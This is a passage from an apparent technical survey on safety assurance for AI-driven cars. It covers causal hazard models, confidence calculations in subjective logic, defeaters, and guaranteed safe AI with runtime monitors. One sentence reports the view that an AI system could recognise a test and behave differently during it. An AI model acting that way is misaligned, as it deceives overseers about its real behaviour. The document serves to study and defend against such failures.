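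Consecutive misses are more dangerous than scattered ones, but neither an ordinary fault tree nor this network represents the order of errors over time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) address this with fault trees that contain patterns of successive errors. They derive the patterns from the system design, the driving scenarios and the harmful events the engineers want to prevent.

### From a causal model to requirements, tests and monitors

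*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes one model for several of these tasks. A Structural Causal World Model describes conditions in the environment, the context and the system, and defines the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. It combines causal dependencies, probabilities and logical constraints, such as a speed limit, in a form that software can check. Zou and colleagues intend it to narrow the semantic gap when engineers define safety requirements.

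They illustrate the method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements in examples from autonomous driving. They present it as applicable to any domain, but driving examples alone cannot establish that. They also expect the model to provide a basis for runtime monitoring and for verifying probabilistic guarantees.

The pedestrian detector can show how one model could serve all these purposes. Part of a structural causal model for the car might consist of these equations:

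*Rain := noise₁*

*Braking rate := f(Rain, noise₂)*

*Detection distance := g(Rain, Clothing, Lighting, noise₃)*

*Stopping distance := speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)*

The hazard exists when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the detection distance is shorter than the stopping distance. Rain affects both distances. Suppose the detector first finds a person at 60 metres in clear weather but 35 metres in rain, and the car needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road but 39 metres on a wet one.

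If one team tests the camera in rain and assumes a dry road, the result is acceptable because the camera can see 35 metres ahead and the car needs 21 metres to stop. Another team tests the brakes on a wet road and assumes a clear view. Its result is also acceptable because the car needs 39 metres to stop and the camera can see 60. In real rain, the car needs 39 metres to stop but the camera can see only 35. The engineers can find this hazard from the equations by tracing how rain affects both viewing distance and stopping distance.

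They can then compare remedies by intervening on the model. If they set the speed to 45 km/h, the stopping distance on a wet road falls to about 32 metres. In rain, the new requirement could be a speed limit of 45 km/h or a detector that finds pedestrians at 39 metres. A real requirement would add a margin, because the noise terms make both distances vary.

The equations also show which conditions to test together. The team must combine rain on the camera with a wet road. It must also test clothing and lighting together, because both affect the detection distance and the effect of one can depend on the other, as it did for the Mazda in the reflective-clothing tests.

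During operation, the engineers could monitor the braking rate and the distance at which the car first detects pedestrians, separately for wet and dry weather. If detection distances in rain fall below 35 metres, the measurements contradict a particular equation, and the engineers can trace that equation to the speed limit that relies on it.

Many AI researchers use "world model" differently, to mean an AI system's learned internal predictor of what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) says that such predictors can learn statistical patterns very well, but usually leave operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety limits outside the model. A predictor may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but safety engineers also need to know how a drop in visibility or a degraded sensor changes the risk.

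*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that predictors trained on video alone are unlikely to learn reliable models of how objects move and interact, because the effects of an action also depend on physical properties and causal relationships. For example, a video of a wet road may not show how slippery it is. Learned predictors can still contribute to a model for safety assurance, for instance by suggesting how pedestrians tend to move, as long as engineers check those suggestions separately.

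### Updating the risk while the car is driving

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, develop a hazard analysis into a calculation that runs during operation. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver leaves it at a drop-off area. The car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

They first list the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the kinds of condition each ability depends on. They then take a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind other objects, and work backwards through a fault tree to its causes. They link each cause at the bottom of the tree to measurable conditions. Failure to detect the obstacle is linked to rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun, among others, and failure to brake is linked to road surface and speed.

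The engineers next divide each condition into numerical ranges. Heavy rain, for example, begins at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the densest fog limits visibility to less than 60 metres. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with evidence about the neural network's training data, robustness and tests. During operation, sensors supply the current conditions, and the Bayesian network calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

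Conditioning is the right calculation for such a monitor, because it takes the weather as given and the car needs only a prediction. Choosing a response, however, raises a causal question. If records show fewer detection failures at low speed, the reason may be that cars drive slowly in well-lit places. Slowing down elsewhere would then reduce failures less than the records suggest.

The same problem can affect the limits of the ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose refining those limits with decision trees, which learn simple rules from simulated drives. When the sun angle is low, one pair of learned rules places conditions inside the ODD if the car's lights are at or below about 60 lux, and outside it if they are brighter. Another pair, for fast driving in heavy rain, permits fog values only up to 2,615. The paper measures fog by visibility in metres, so this pair appears to allow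 driving in thicker fog and forbid it in thinner fog.

The rules could reflect a real effect of bright lights in the simulation, such as glare, or the combinations that happened to occur in the simulated drives. An engineer can find out which by repeating the same drives and changing only the lights or the fog, which is an intervention. Adopting the rules without this check could lead the car to dim its lights to stay within its ODD.

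Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the entire ODD from data. They give each recorded operating condition a bell-shaped zone of influence. A new condition close to a recorded one gets a value near 1 from it, and a distant condition gets a value near 0. The method combines these values as follows:

*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))*

If two recorded conditions give a new one the values 0.6 and 0.5, and all others are too far away to matter, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition belongs to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold, which engineers calibrate with conditions they have set aside. If a condition they know is outside the ODD gets too high a value, the method shrinks the zones around its neighbours until the value is low enough.

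This representation can have gaps and curved edges, whereas a simple shape drawn around all the data might include regions where nobody has operated the system. Christensen and colleagues checked the method on synthetic problems and a real aviation case. A monitor could use it to detect that a flight has entered unfamiliar conditions, but not to determine why those conditions are dangerous or what to do about them. The method also cannot take into account conditions missing from the records, such as reflective clothing.

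### Whether causal models make requirements more complete

The rain example shows one way a causal model can add a missing requirement, by bringing together facts that two teams might otherwise keep apart. Finding a cause that nobody included in the model is a different problem, which depends largely on who supplies the graph.

Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows in the causal graph and to take the probabilities from data, because experts understand mechanisms but often misjudge numbers. But these may be the same experts who wrote the original hazard list, in which case the graph could miss the same hazards. For example, the designers of Uber's test vehicle did not account for jaywalkers, and they would probably have left them out of a causal graph too.

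Checking a graph against records can reveal some of its mistakes. In the two-sensor network, dense traffic affects sensor 1 only by hiding objects. Sensor 1 should therefore miss the same proportion of objects in dense and light traffic when the objects are the same size and hidden to the same degree. If it misses more in dense traffic, the graph lacks an arrow or a variable. An ordinary list of conditions provides no such evidence that something is missing.

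Other graphs cannot be checked this way. The graph for the brightness example connects each of its three variables to the other two, so it fits any pattern in records of those variables. Engineers would have to photograph the same scenes under different lighting to find out whether light has the effect they assumed. They can test the effects of clothing and street lamps on a track, and those of many more conditions in simulation, provided that the simulator reproduces the relevant physics.

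The amount of work also grows with the number of variables. The two-sensor network has seven variables and needs 42 separate probabilities, whereas a table of every possible combination, without the graph, would need 431. This reduction depends on each variable having few direct causes. Sensor 1 has two causes with three values each, which makes nine cases. Adding reflective clothing as a yes-or-no cause would double this to 18, and ten causes with three values each would produce 59,049.

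Each case also needs data. In the constructed tables, sensor 1 misses 0.25% of large objects in plain view. Engineers would need about 40,000 independent examples of that case alone to estimate such a low rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. They can use fewer if they assume that the miss rate changes smoothly with rain or distance, but they then have to justify that assumption.

Building a causal graph remains difficult even when software infers the arrows from data. Seven variables can form more than a billion graphs without loops, and some of these cannot be told apart using recorded data alone. Real traffic is also hard to model because the number of road users keeps changing, while an ordinary structural causal model has a fixed set of variables. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) proposes additions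 to represent systems that change over time and interactions between vehicles.

The completeness of an analysis is also hard to measure. *AV-SLAF*, which combines a systems-theoretic hazard analysis with trees of causes, produced 84 pairs for automated port vehicles, each made up of a performance limitation and a triggering condition, but nobody knows how many such pairs exist. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same system with some known hazards hidden in its design, let only one team use a causal model, and count the hazards each team finds.

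Companies considering causality-driven development, in which a causal model guides design changes as well as hazard analysis, have little practical evidence to judge it by. Gansch works at the car-parts supplier Bosch, but the paper's data are constructed, and the team's next task is validation with data from a real system. Model-based methods are also hard to learn and add modelling work to each project. A company could start by modelling one triggering condition that has already caused failures, such as rain, and compare the model's predictions with new test results before extending the model to the rest of the ODD.

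## 2022–2026: calculating and challenging confidence in the evidence

Comparing a causal model's predictions with new test results is useful only if engineers can trust the results. If a pedestrian detector finds 95.2% of the people in a set of test pictures, that figure describes only how one network performed on those pictures. Engineers must make several assumptions to use it as evidence for a safety claim about the people the car will meet on the road, and researchers have recently tried to calculate how much doubt each assumption adds.

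One assumption is that the labels are right. Testers calculate a detector's recall by comparing its output with human-drawn boxes. Suppose the detector found 4,760 of 5,000 labelled pedestrians, but the labellers overlooked another 120 people in dark coats, whom the detector also missed. Its real recall would be 4,760 out of 5,120, or just under 93%, so it would fail the 0.93 threshold it seemed to pass. Such errors are plausible because people who are hard for a labeller to see are often hard for a network to detect.

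The test images must also resemble the images the camera will capture in use. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, arrange these dependencies in three layers. A claim about the network depends on the data, and a claim about the data depends on how well the engineers have described the task and its surroundings. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. For a test score, it means not knowing how far the measured failure rate is from the failure rate in operation.

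### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning developed by Audun Jøsang, represents this lack of knowledge as a separate number. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to one. Suppose engineers have *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it. They add a constant *W*, usually 2, to the number of observations and call the total *N*. Each part of the opinion is then a share of *N*:

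*b = r/N*

*d = s/N*

*u = W/N*

*W* determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. A fourth number, the base rate *a*, is the probability the engineers would assign without any evidence, usually 0.5. The expected probability is *b + au*, so the base rate is the fraction of the uncertainty that is added to belief.

A detector that finds 19 of 20 pedestrians and one that finds 1,900 of 2,000 both have a recall of 95%. The first gets a belief of 0.864 and an uncertainty of 0.091, while the second gets a belief of 0.949 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

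Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, the same family that Denney and Pai used for the barriers on the runway. With the usual constants, its parameters are *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. For the detector with 20 tests, 95% of the distribution lies between about 76% and 99% recall; for the other detector, the range is about 94% to 96%. A cautious engineer would compare the lower end of the range, rather than the average, with the safety target.

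### How doubts about the data lower a test result

Engineers can combine a test result with an opinion about whether the data behind it are trustworthy. Herd and Burton use an operation called trust discounting. If *t* is the belief that the data are sound, the new opinion is:

*new belief = t × b*

*new disbelief = t × d*

*new uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d)*

Any doubt about the data therefore becomes uncertainty about the result. This is reasonable because a test case with a wrong label does not show whether the detector was right.

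Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, combine opinions in subjective logic to work out how confidently engineers can use test evidence to judge a safety requirement. An example with invented figures shows what such a calculation can reveal. Suppose the requirement is a recall of at least 98%, and the network passes 39,800 test cases and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. A check of 1,000 labels finds 997 correct, and the supplier of the data states that they are 99.5% representative. An opinion with belief 0.99 and uncertainty 0.01 has an expected value of 99.5%, and using it for the supplier's statement gives these results:

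| Included in the calculation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test counts alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test counts and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Test counts, label check and supplier's statement | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected recall still exceeds the target, but the lower bound no longer does. The final range is as wide as if the engineers had tested only about 130 pictures instead of 40,000. Testing another 40,000 from the same supplier would barely narrow it, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the label check and the supplier's statement.

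The 98.76% figure also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, the calculation treats half the uncertainty as failure. An engineer who chose 0.9, on the grounds that detectors of this kind usually work, would get 99.4% from the same evidence.

A simpler calculation provides a check. Three errors in 1,000 labels are compatible with a true error rate of almost 0.9%. If every such error concealed a miss, recall would fall from 99.5% to about 98.6%. If the network also failed in every case of a kind missing from the test data, and such cases made up 0.5% of those on the road, recall would be about 98.1%, which still meets the target. Recall would fall below the target, to 97.6%, if they made up 1%. The decision therefore depends on the supplier's figure, and the engineers should ask how the supplier arrived at it.

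Herd and Burton did a similar calculation for a real network trained to recognise German traffic signs. The network recognised 470 of 480 pictures of construction signs, a recall of 98%. They report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%, but that range matches a 99% interval. The 95% interval is about 96.2% to 98.9%.

Herd and Burton then lower the result to allow for poor calibration, a mismatch between the network's stated confidence and how often it is right, and advise assuming a recall of at most 94%. This step is questionable because, if poor calibration made the network misread a sign, the test would already have counted that as a miss. Their last step has a firmer basis and a larger effect. If the data cover only 90% of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower end of the range falls to 70%. They acknowledge that such ranges still need to be tested against the real statistical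 uncertainty.

### Updating the opinion during operation

Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues extend the method to a system in use. They simulated a car that detects traffic cones at motorway road works. In tests before operation, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. During operation, a safety performance indicator counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance in one camera frame. Software groups the frames into windows of ten and turns each window into an opinion.

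The update first combines the old opinion with the new one by cumulative fusion, which here amounts to adding up the counts. A "refuting challenger" then moves some of the belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) introduced such challengers in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* to include reasons for doubt in a calculated argument. In the cone detector, the challenger is the opinion that the indicator does not hold, and it moves belief in proportion to the belief in that opinion.

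Consider a window with nine good frames and one violation. The opinion about the indicator has a disbelief of 1/12, so the challenge has a belief of 1/12. If the challenger moves exactly that share of the belief, the calculation runs as follows:

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before the window | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| Indicator during the window | 0.7500 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 |
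| Claim after fusion | 0.9556 | 0.0436 | 0.0008 |
| Claim after the challenge | 0.8759 | 0.1233 | 0.0008 |

One bad frame lowers belief in the claim by about eight percentage points. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which only adds the counts, would lower the expected probability from 95.62% to 95.60%. After the penalty, belief would take about 440 consecutive windows without a violation to recover. Recovery is faster in Herd and Heinemann's simulation because they start with extra uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

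This strong reaction is intended to make a violation prompt immediate action. In the simulated scenarios, belief drops and then recovers slowly when the detector misses several cones, probably because some cones hide others.

When a claim permits some violations, the rule can make engineers lose confidence in a detector that satisfies the claim. Suppose a claim allows violations in 5% of frames, and the detector commits them in exactly 5%, independently. About 40% of the ten-frame windows will then contain at least one. Each violation reduces belief in the claim by a twelfth, while good frames help less as the total count grows. Starting from the opinion in the table, the expected belief falls to about one half after 160 frames and continues to fall.

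They could avoid this by basing the penalty on the rate of violations. In 1,000 independent frames, a detector at the 5% limit would produce more than 65 bad frames less than 2% of the time, so seeing more than 65 would be a good reason to doubt the claim. But successive frames are rarely independent, and a real threshold would have to allow for that. Herd and Heinemann also assume that windows are independent and plan to relax this assumption. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which would reduce false alarms but also delay the response. The immediate penalty is best suited to events that should never happen.

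A second difficulty is that a belief of 0.956 starts as an estimate of how often the detector finds a cone, not as the probability that the detector meets its requirement. The initial opinion comes from counts of cones, and the update adds counts of frames. With 2,334 hits and 106 misses, a claim that recall is at least 93% would start with the same belief as a claim that it is at least 98%, although the first is almost certainly true and the second almost certainly false. Engineers can avoid the problem by comparing the lower end of the range with the target, as in the example with 98% recall.

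### Writing down reasons for doubt

When a calculated belief falls, engineers cannot tell from the number alone what is wrong. In another approach, they must write down their doubts as defeaters, which can concern a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it, although the claim may still be true.

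In the safety argument for the automated car, the test result Sn1 supports goal G2, that the risk of the car holding its speed towards a pedestrian is acceptably low. "The test pictures show nobody in reflective clothing" is an undercutting defeater. "On a test track, the car drove into a dummy with reflective strips without slowing" is a rebutting defeater. Another undercutting defeater is that the evidence concerns an earlier version of the system, a flaw that *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives as an example.

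That manifesto proposes a more rigorous form of assurance case, in which the search for defeaters has the same role as the search for hazards in engineering. To counter confirmation bias, it recommends asking how strongly a piece of evidence supports the opposite of the claim. For instance, a detector that recognises people in any clothing might have a 99% chance of passing the test with ordinary clothes, and one that cannot recognise reflective strips might have a 98% chance. Engineers would then learn almost nothing from a pass about which detector they have, however many pictures the test contained.

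GSN's dialectic extension records such doubts in the diagram as challenge claims and counter-evidence, like those that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use to choose monitors. If a challenge succeeds, the engineer marks the challenged element as defeated. A colleague can also challenge the challenge, since it is a claim. Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case by listing the reasons why the top claim could be false and refuting them.

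Engineers resolve a defeater by investigating it. Suppose they test the detector on 500 pictures of people in reflective strips. If it finds 480, or 96%, they have refuted the defeater and can leave the claim as it was. If it finds 50, they have demonstrated a fault and have to retrain the detector, add another sensor or narrow the claim, for example by excluding road works from the operational design domain. If they exclude road works, they then have to ask whether the car can recognise them before it reaches them.

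Engineers may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt. For example, they might accept three errors found in a check of 1,000 labels if the detector passes by a wide enough margin that such errors would not change the result. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an Assurance 2.0 case is incomplete and its top claim unsupported until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The paper adds that new threats can appear after deployment, so teams also need a way to investigate the most significant defeaters first.

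A team under pressure could meet this condition by accepting every doubt it has no time to investigate. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater, including its rationale, its possible impact and the assumptions behind the assessment. The rationale matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers check the reasoning. In the Nimrod safety case, the project team would have had to record why it considered the fire hazard tolerable, though this would have helped only if the independent adviser had read the record.

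There is no reliable way to tell when the list of defeaters is complete. Goodenough and colleagues, whose method Herd and Burton describe, express confidence as the number of eliminated defeaters out of the total, such as three out of five. This does not mean a probability of 60%, and an author can easily inflate the score. Adding ten trivial defeaters and refuting them all would raise it to 13 out of 15, even though the two original doubts would remain.

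### The dispute over numbers

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals, most of which used Bayesian networks or forms of evidence theory related to subjective logic. Proponents had usually supported a technique with one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every technique could give an implausible answer. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

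A reasonable formula can mislead. Suppose engineers multiply the probabilities of independent claims to get the probability that all of them hold. Twenty claims at 95% each give a total of 36%. If the engineers merge the same content into two broad claims and again assign 95% to each, the total is 90%. The more detailed argument gets the lower score, even though it describes the same car and is easier to check.

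Combining evidence can also produce misleading results. In a well-known example, two experts consider three possible causes. One assigns 99% to the first and 1% to the third, and the other assigns 99% to the second and 1% to the third. Dempster's rule, a standard method in evidence theory, discards everything on which they conflict and gives the third cause 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

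Another objection, raised in *Defeater Cards*, is that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. An unchecked figure can create the same illusion without manipulation. In the earlier example, nobody had checked the supplier's 99.5%, but once it entered the calculation it looked as precise as a count of 40,000 test cases.

Jøsang replies that the example with the experts uses the wrong operation for the situation. Subjective logic offers several ways to combine opinions, and engineers must choose the one that matches how the evidence arose. This answers the objection to Dempster's rule, but the engineer may choose wrongly. If two test reports use the same pictures and the engineer treats the reports as independent, fusion will count each picture twice and roughly halve the uncertainty.

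*Certus* (2025) is a programming language for confidence assessment that represents confidence with fuzzy sets, in which a value can partly belong to a category such as "high". Engineers write their own formulas for passing confidence up the argument, so nobody can prove in advance that all formulas will treat defeaters sensibly. Instead, the software checks the formulas before each calculation against 12 rules for how defeaters should affect confidence. This can catch a formula that behaves wrongly, but not a confidence value that has no good basis.

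Numbers can represent the many doubts that weaken a claim without refuting it, whereas a purely qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. The calculation for the 98% target also showed that the engineers should check the supplier's statement before they tested more pictures. Most of Graydon and Holloway's criticism does not apply to this use, because the engineers need only see which input changes the result most. But approving a car because its confidence exceeds 95% would require evidence that arguments with higher scores correspond to safer systems, and the proponents have not yet provided it.

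### Calculating through a whole argument

A safety case contains many kinds of link, and GSN leaves their effect on confidence to the reader's judgement. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign an operation in subjective logic to each kind. When one statement supports another, the engineers give two opinions about the link, one for the case where the supporting statement is true and one for the case where it is false. In terms of expected probabilities:

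*P(claim) = P(support) × P(claim if support true) + P(not support) × P(claim if support false)*

The engineers must justify both opinions about the link, so strong evidence can no longer mask a weak inference. When several statements support one claim, the engineers must also say how they support it. The operation for combining the statements depends on whether they are separate claims that must all hold or items of evidence for the same claim, and on whether the evidence is independent.

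The method treats assumptions similarly. The top goal G1, that the car poses an acceptably low risk to pedestrians, depends on assumption A1, that the analysis found all credible hazards. Suppose the engineers put the chance of G1 at 95% if A1 is true and 60% if it is false, and the chance of A1 at 80%. The overall chance of G1 is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. They can also report 95% "given A1", and the condition then stays attached to every claim further up. If they include A1 in the calculation, the method marks it as used so that nobody applies it twice.

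The formula draws attention to the 80% value, which an ordinary GSN diagram would not contain. But it does not help the engineers justify that value, and they have little basis for judging what they have overlooked.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, had used the same formula to structure an argument about recognising construction signs. In one branch, they argue that the network recognises each sign if the camera works and the weather is within specification. In the other, they argue that if one of these assumptions fails, the car detects the failure and switches the function off. Safety cases often neglect the second branch, but the formula can't be calculated without it. For a car that never checks its assumptions, the probability entered for that branch would have to be low.

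### Confidence that depends on the situation

All these calculations still start from a test result, and a single result can average over very different conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate opinion for each. They tested the method on a detector trained with BDD100K, a large collection of American driving pictures. For people, the validation pictures gave these results:

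| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the figure for clear days, so it does not show the failure in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more data. But 22 people are enough to show a serious problem if the detections are independent, because the 95% range is roughly 10% to 44%, far below the daytime figure. The range would be wider if many of the 22 people appeared in the same few pictures.

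CUBICS can also combine the separate opinions into one, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The expected recall is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same pictures. The uncertainty is about 21 times as high as in the pooled result, because it now includes the lack of data on rare situations and doubt about how rare they are. The separate opinions are useful when the car moves to a new place. If a fifth of the people it met were in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the expected recall would be 57%.

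Unlike most earlier proposals, this one has been tested against known failure rates. Herd and colleagues set a failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, then simulated 5,000 operating cycles in these conditions. The estimates approached the true rates and remained less certain in the rarer combinations. However, the software received the current combination directly from the simulation, whereas a real car has to infer it from its sensors.

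When the situation is unclear, CUBICS divides each observation between the possible situations. If the weather software gives an 80% probability of clear weather and 20% of fog, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in clear weather and 0.2 of a miss in fog. Suppose the detector misses 5% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, fog is present a fifth of the time, and the weather software cannot distinguish the two, so it always gives the same 80/20 split. Both estimates will then approach the overall miss rate of 19%. As the counts grow, the calculated uncertainty will shrink towards zero, even though the estimate for fog is far below the true rate of 75%.

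Herd and colleagues tested a related error by moving up to half of the clear-day results into the records for other situations. Even small transfers made the estimates for fog too favourable, because there were so few real fog observations to offset the misplaced ones. Herd and colleagues conclude that such errors mostly make the method behave like a pooled estimate and do not lead to false precision. That conclusion holds less well for a persistent error, which keeps adding evidence to the wrong record for as long as the car drives.

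The division into situations also has to include the conditions that affect detection. BDD100K records the weather and the time of day but not what people wear, so if a detector missed everyone in reflective strips, its failures would be spread across all the situations. Adding reflective strips as a yes-or-no condition would double the number of situations and leave fewer observations in each. Even without that condition, the test pictures contained only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. With the usual constants, this gives an expected recall of 33% and an uncertainty of 0.67.

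## 2024–2026: proofs that depend on a model of the world

A test set with only one truck on a foggy night shows very little about how a detector handles trucks in fog. A mathematical proof can cover untested situations, provided that a model describes them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that the most dangerous AI systems need guarantees of this kind. In their view, tests alone cannot justify enough confidence, partly because an AI system could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

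### What the guarantee covers

The guaranteed safe AI approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification within the world model. It may produce a proof that the AI always does, or an upper limit on the probability that the AI does not.

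In symbols, π is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and *m* is the world model. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a trip without a collision. The verifier calculates or estimates this value:

*ψ(π, m)*

For the automated car, a proof might show that it avoids all pedestrians with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ on a trip through the modelled streets. That leaves open whether real streets behave like the model and whether the specification covers everything people mean by safety. The proof may also not apply if the hardware fails to carry out the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

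The world model can leave some predictions open. For example, it can allow a pedestrian at the kerb either to wait or to step out, without giving probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe in both cases. This caution can limit how fast the car may drive. Suppose the model allows a person to step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. With the half-second delay and wet-road braking used earlier, the car can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at about 23 km/h or less, so the verifier would reject any policy that passes parked vans faster than that. The engineers could get a proof for 50 km/h by leaving such pedestrians out of the model, but the proof would not show that the car is safe when one steps out.

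Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. Learned simulators whose workings nobody can inspect rank near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Structural Causal World Models would belong roughly with the audited causal models. The paper also outlines applications such as household robots and the screening of DNA orders, but these are only proposals.

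### How a wrong model limits the guarantee

Suppose the probability of harm on a trip is at most ε while the model's assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail with probability δ. In the worst case, every such failure leads to harm, so:

*P(harm) ≤ ε + δ*

If ε is 10⁻⁹ and δ is 10⁻³, the bound is about 10⁻³, a million times the figure in the proof. A better proof that reduced ε to 10⁻¹² would lower the bound by only about one part in a million. The engineers would gain far more by reducing δ.

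However, they cannot get δ from the proof. To show with 95% confidence that δ is at most 10⁻³, they would need about 3,000 independent trips on which the assumptions held throughout, and about three billion for 10⁻⁹. They must also recognise a departure from the model when it happens, which is difficult if it involves something they never thought to measure.

A runtime monitor can reduce the risk by checking the assumptions during operation. If it catches 99% of departures and the car always reaches a safe state afterwards, only the missed 1% still count:

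*P(harm) ≤ ε + 0.01 × δ ≈ 10⁻⁵*

This bound assumes that the car always reaches a safe state after an alarm. If it fails to do so after one in ten alarms, the departures that the monitor catches add another 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the bound rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Improving the backup would then help much more than improving the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend having both a monitor and a backup, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

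The guarantee also weakens the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. A policy proved safe in the model then stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and the car takes ten steps a second, this lower bound is about 96.5% for one hour and 70% for ten. They therefore suggest approving some systems for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

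### Monitors derived from a proof

Engineers can derive a monitor from the same model they used in the proof. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University introduced ModelPlex, a method for doing this, in 2014. The engineers describe the controller and the physics in one model and prove that the modelled system stays safe. ModelPlex then turns the model into conditions on measured values and proves that the conditions are correct. As long as the measurements satisfy these conditions, the real system is behaving in a way the model allows, and the safety proof applies to it.

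In one check, the monitor tests each of the controller's commands before the car carries it out, to see whether the model permits it at the current speed and distance. If a neural network outputs a command to accelerate when the car no longer has room to stop, the monitor rejects the command and a simpler controller brakes. This works even if the neural network has not been verified.

Another check compares the car's movement with the modelled physics. Suppose the model assumes the brakes slow the car at a rate of at least 3 metres per second squared. If the car brakes from 14 metres per second, its speed half a second later should be no more than 12.5 metres per second. If the measured speed is 13.2, the car is slowing at only 1.6 metres per second squared, perhaps because of ice. The proof then no longer applies, because its assumption about braking is false.

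A monitor can detect a loss of grip but cannot restore it, and by then the car may already be too close to a pedestrian to stop. Engineers would therefore want to measure grip earlier, for example during gentle braking. The monitor also depends on the sensors. If no sensor has detected the pedestrian, the car's speed and distance from known obstacles can satisfy every condition the monitor checks until the collision.

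### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

A complete proof is rarely possible for a system that includes a neural network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs of some parts with tests of others. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language in which values such as the weather can be random. They then write a contract for each component that states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. To support a contract, they can supply a proof that is checked by Lean, run simulations, or assume that the contract holds with a given probability.

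If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p₁* and *p₂*, both hold together with a probability of at least:

*p₁ + p₂ − 1*

This is the same reasoning as in the ε + δ bound, because the possible failures add up.

Vin and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a simulated emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the software uses the median of the three. The example assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median must be accurate too. A proof of this covers 35% of the simulated conditions, so all the testing time can go to the rest.

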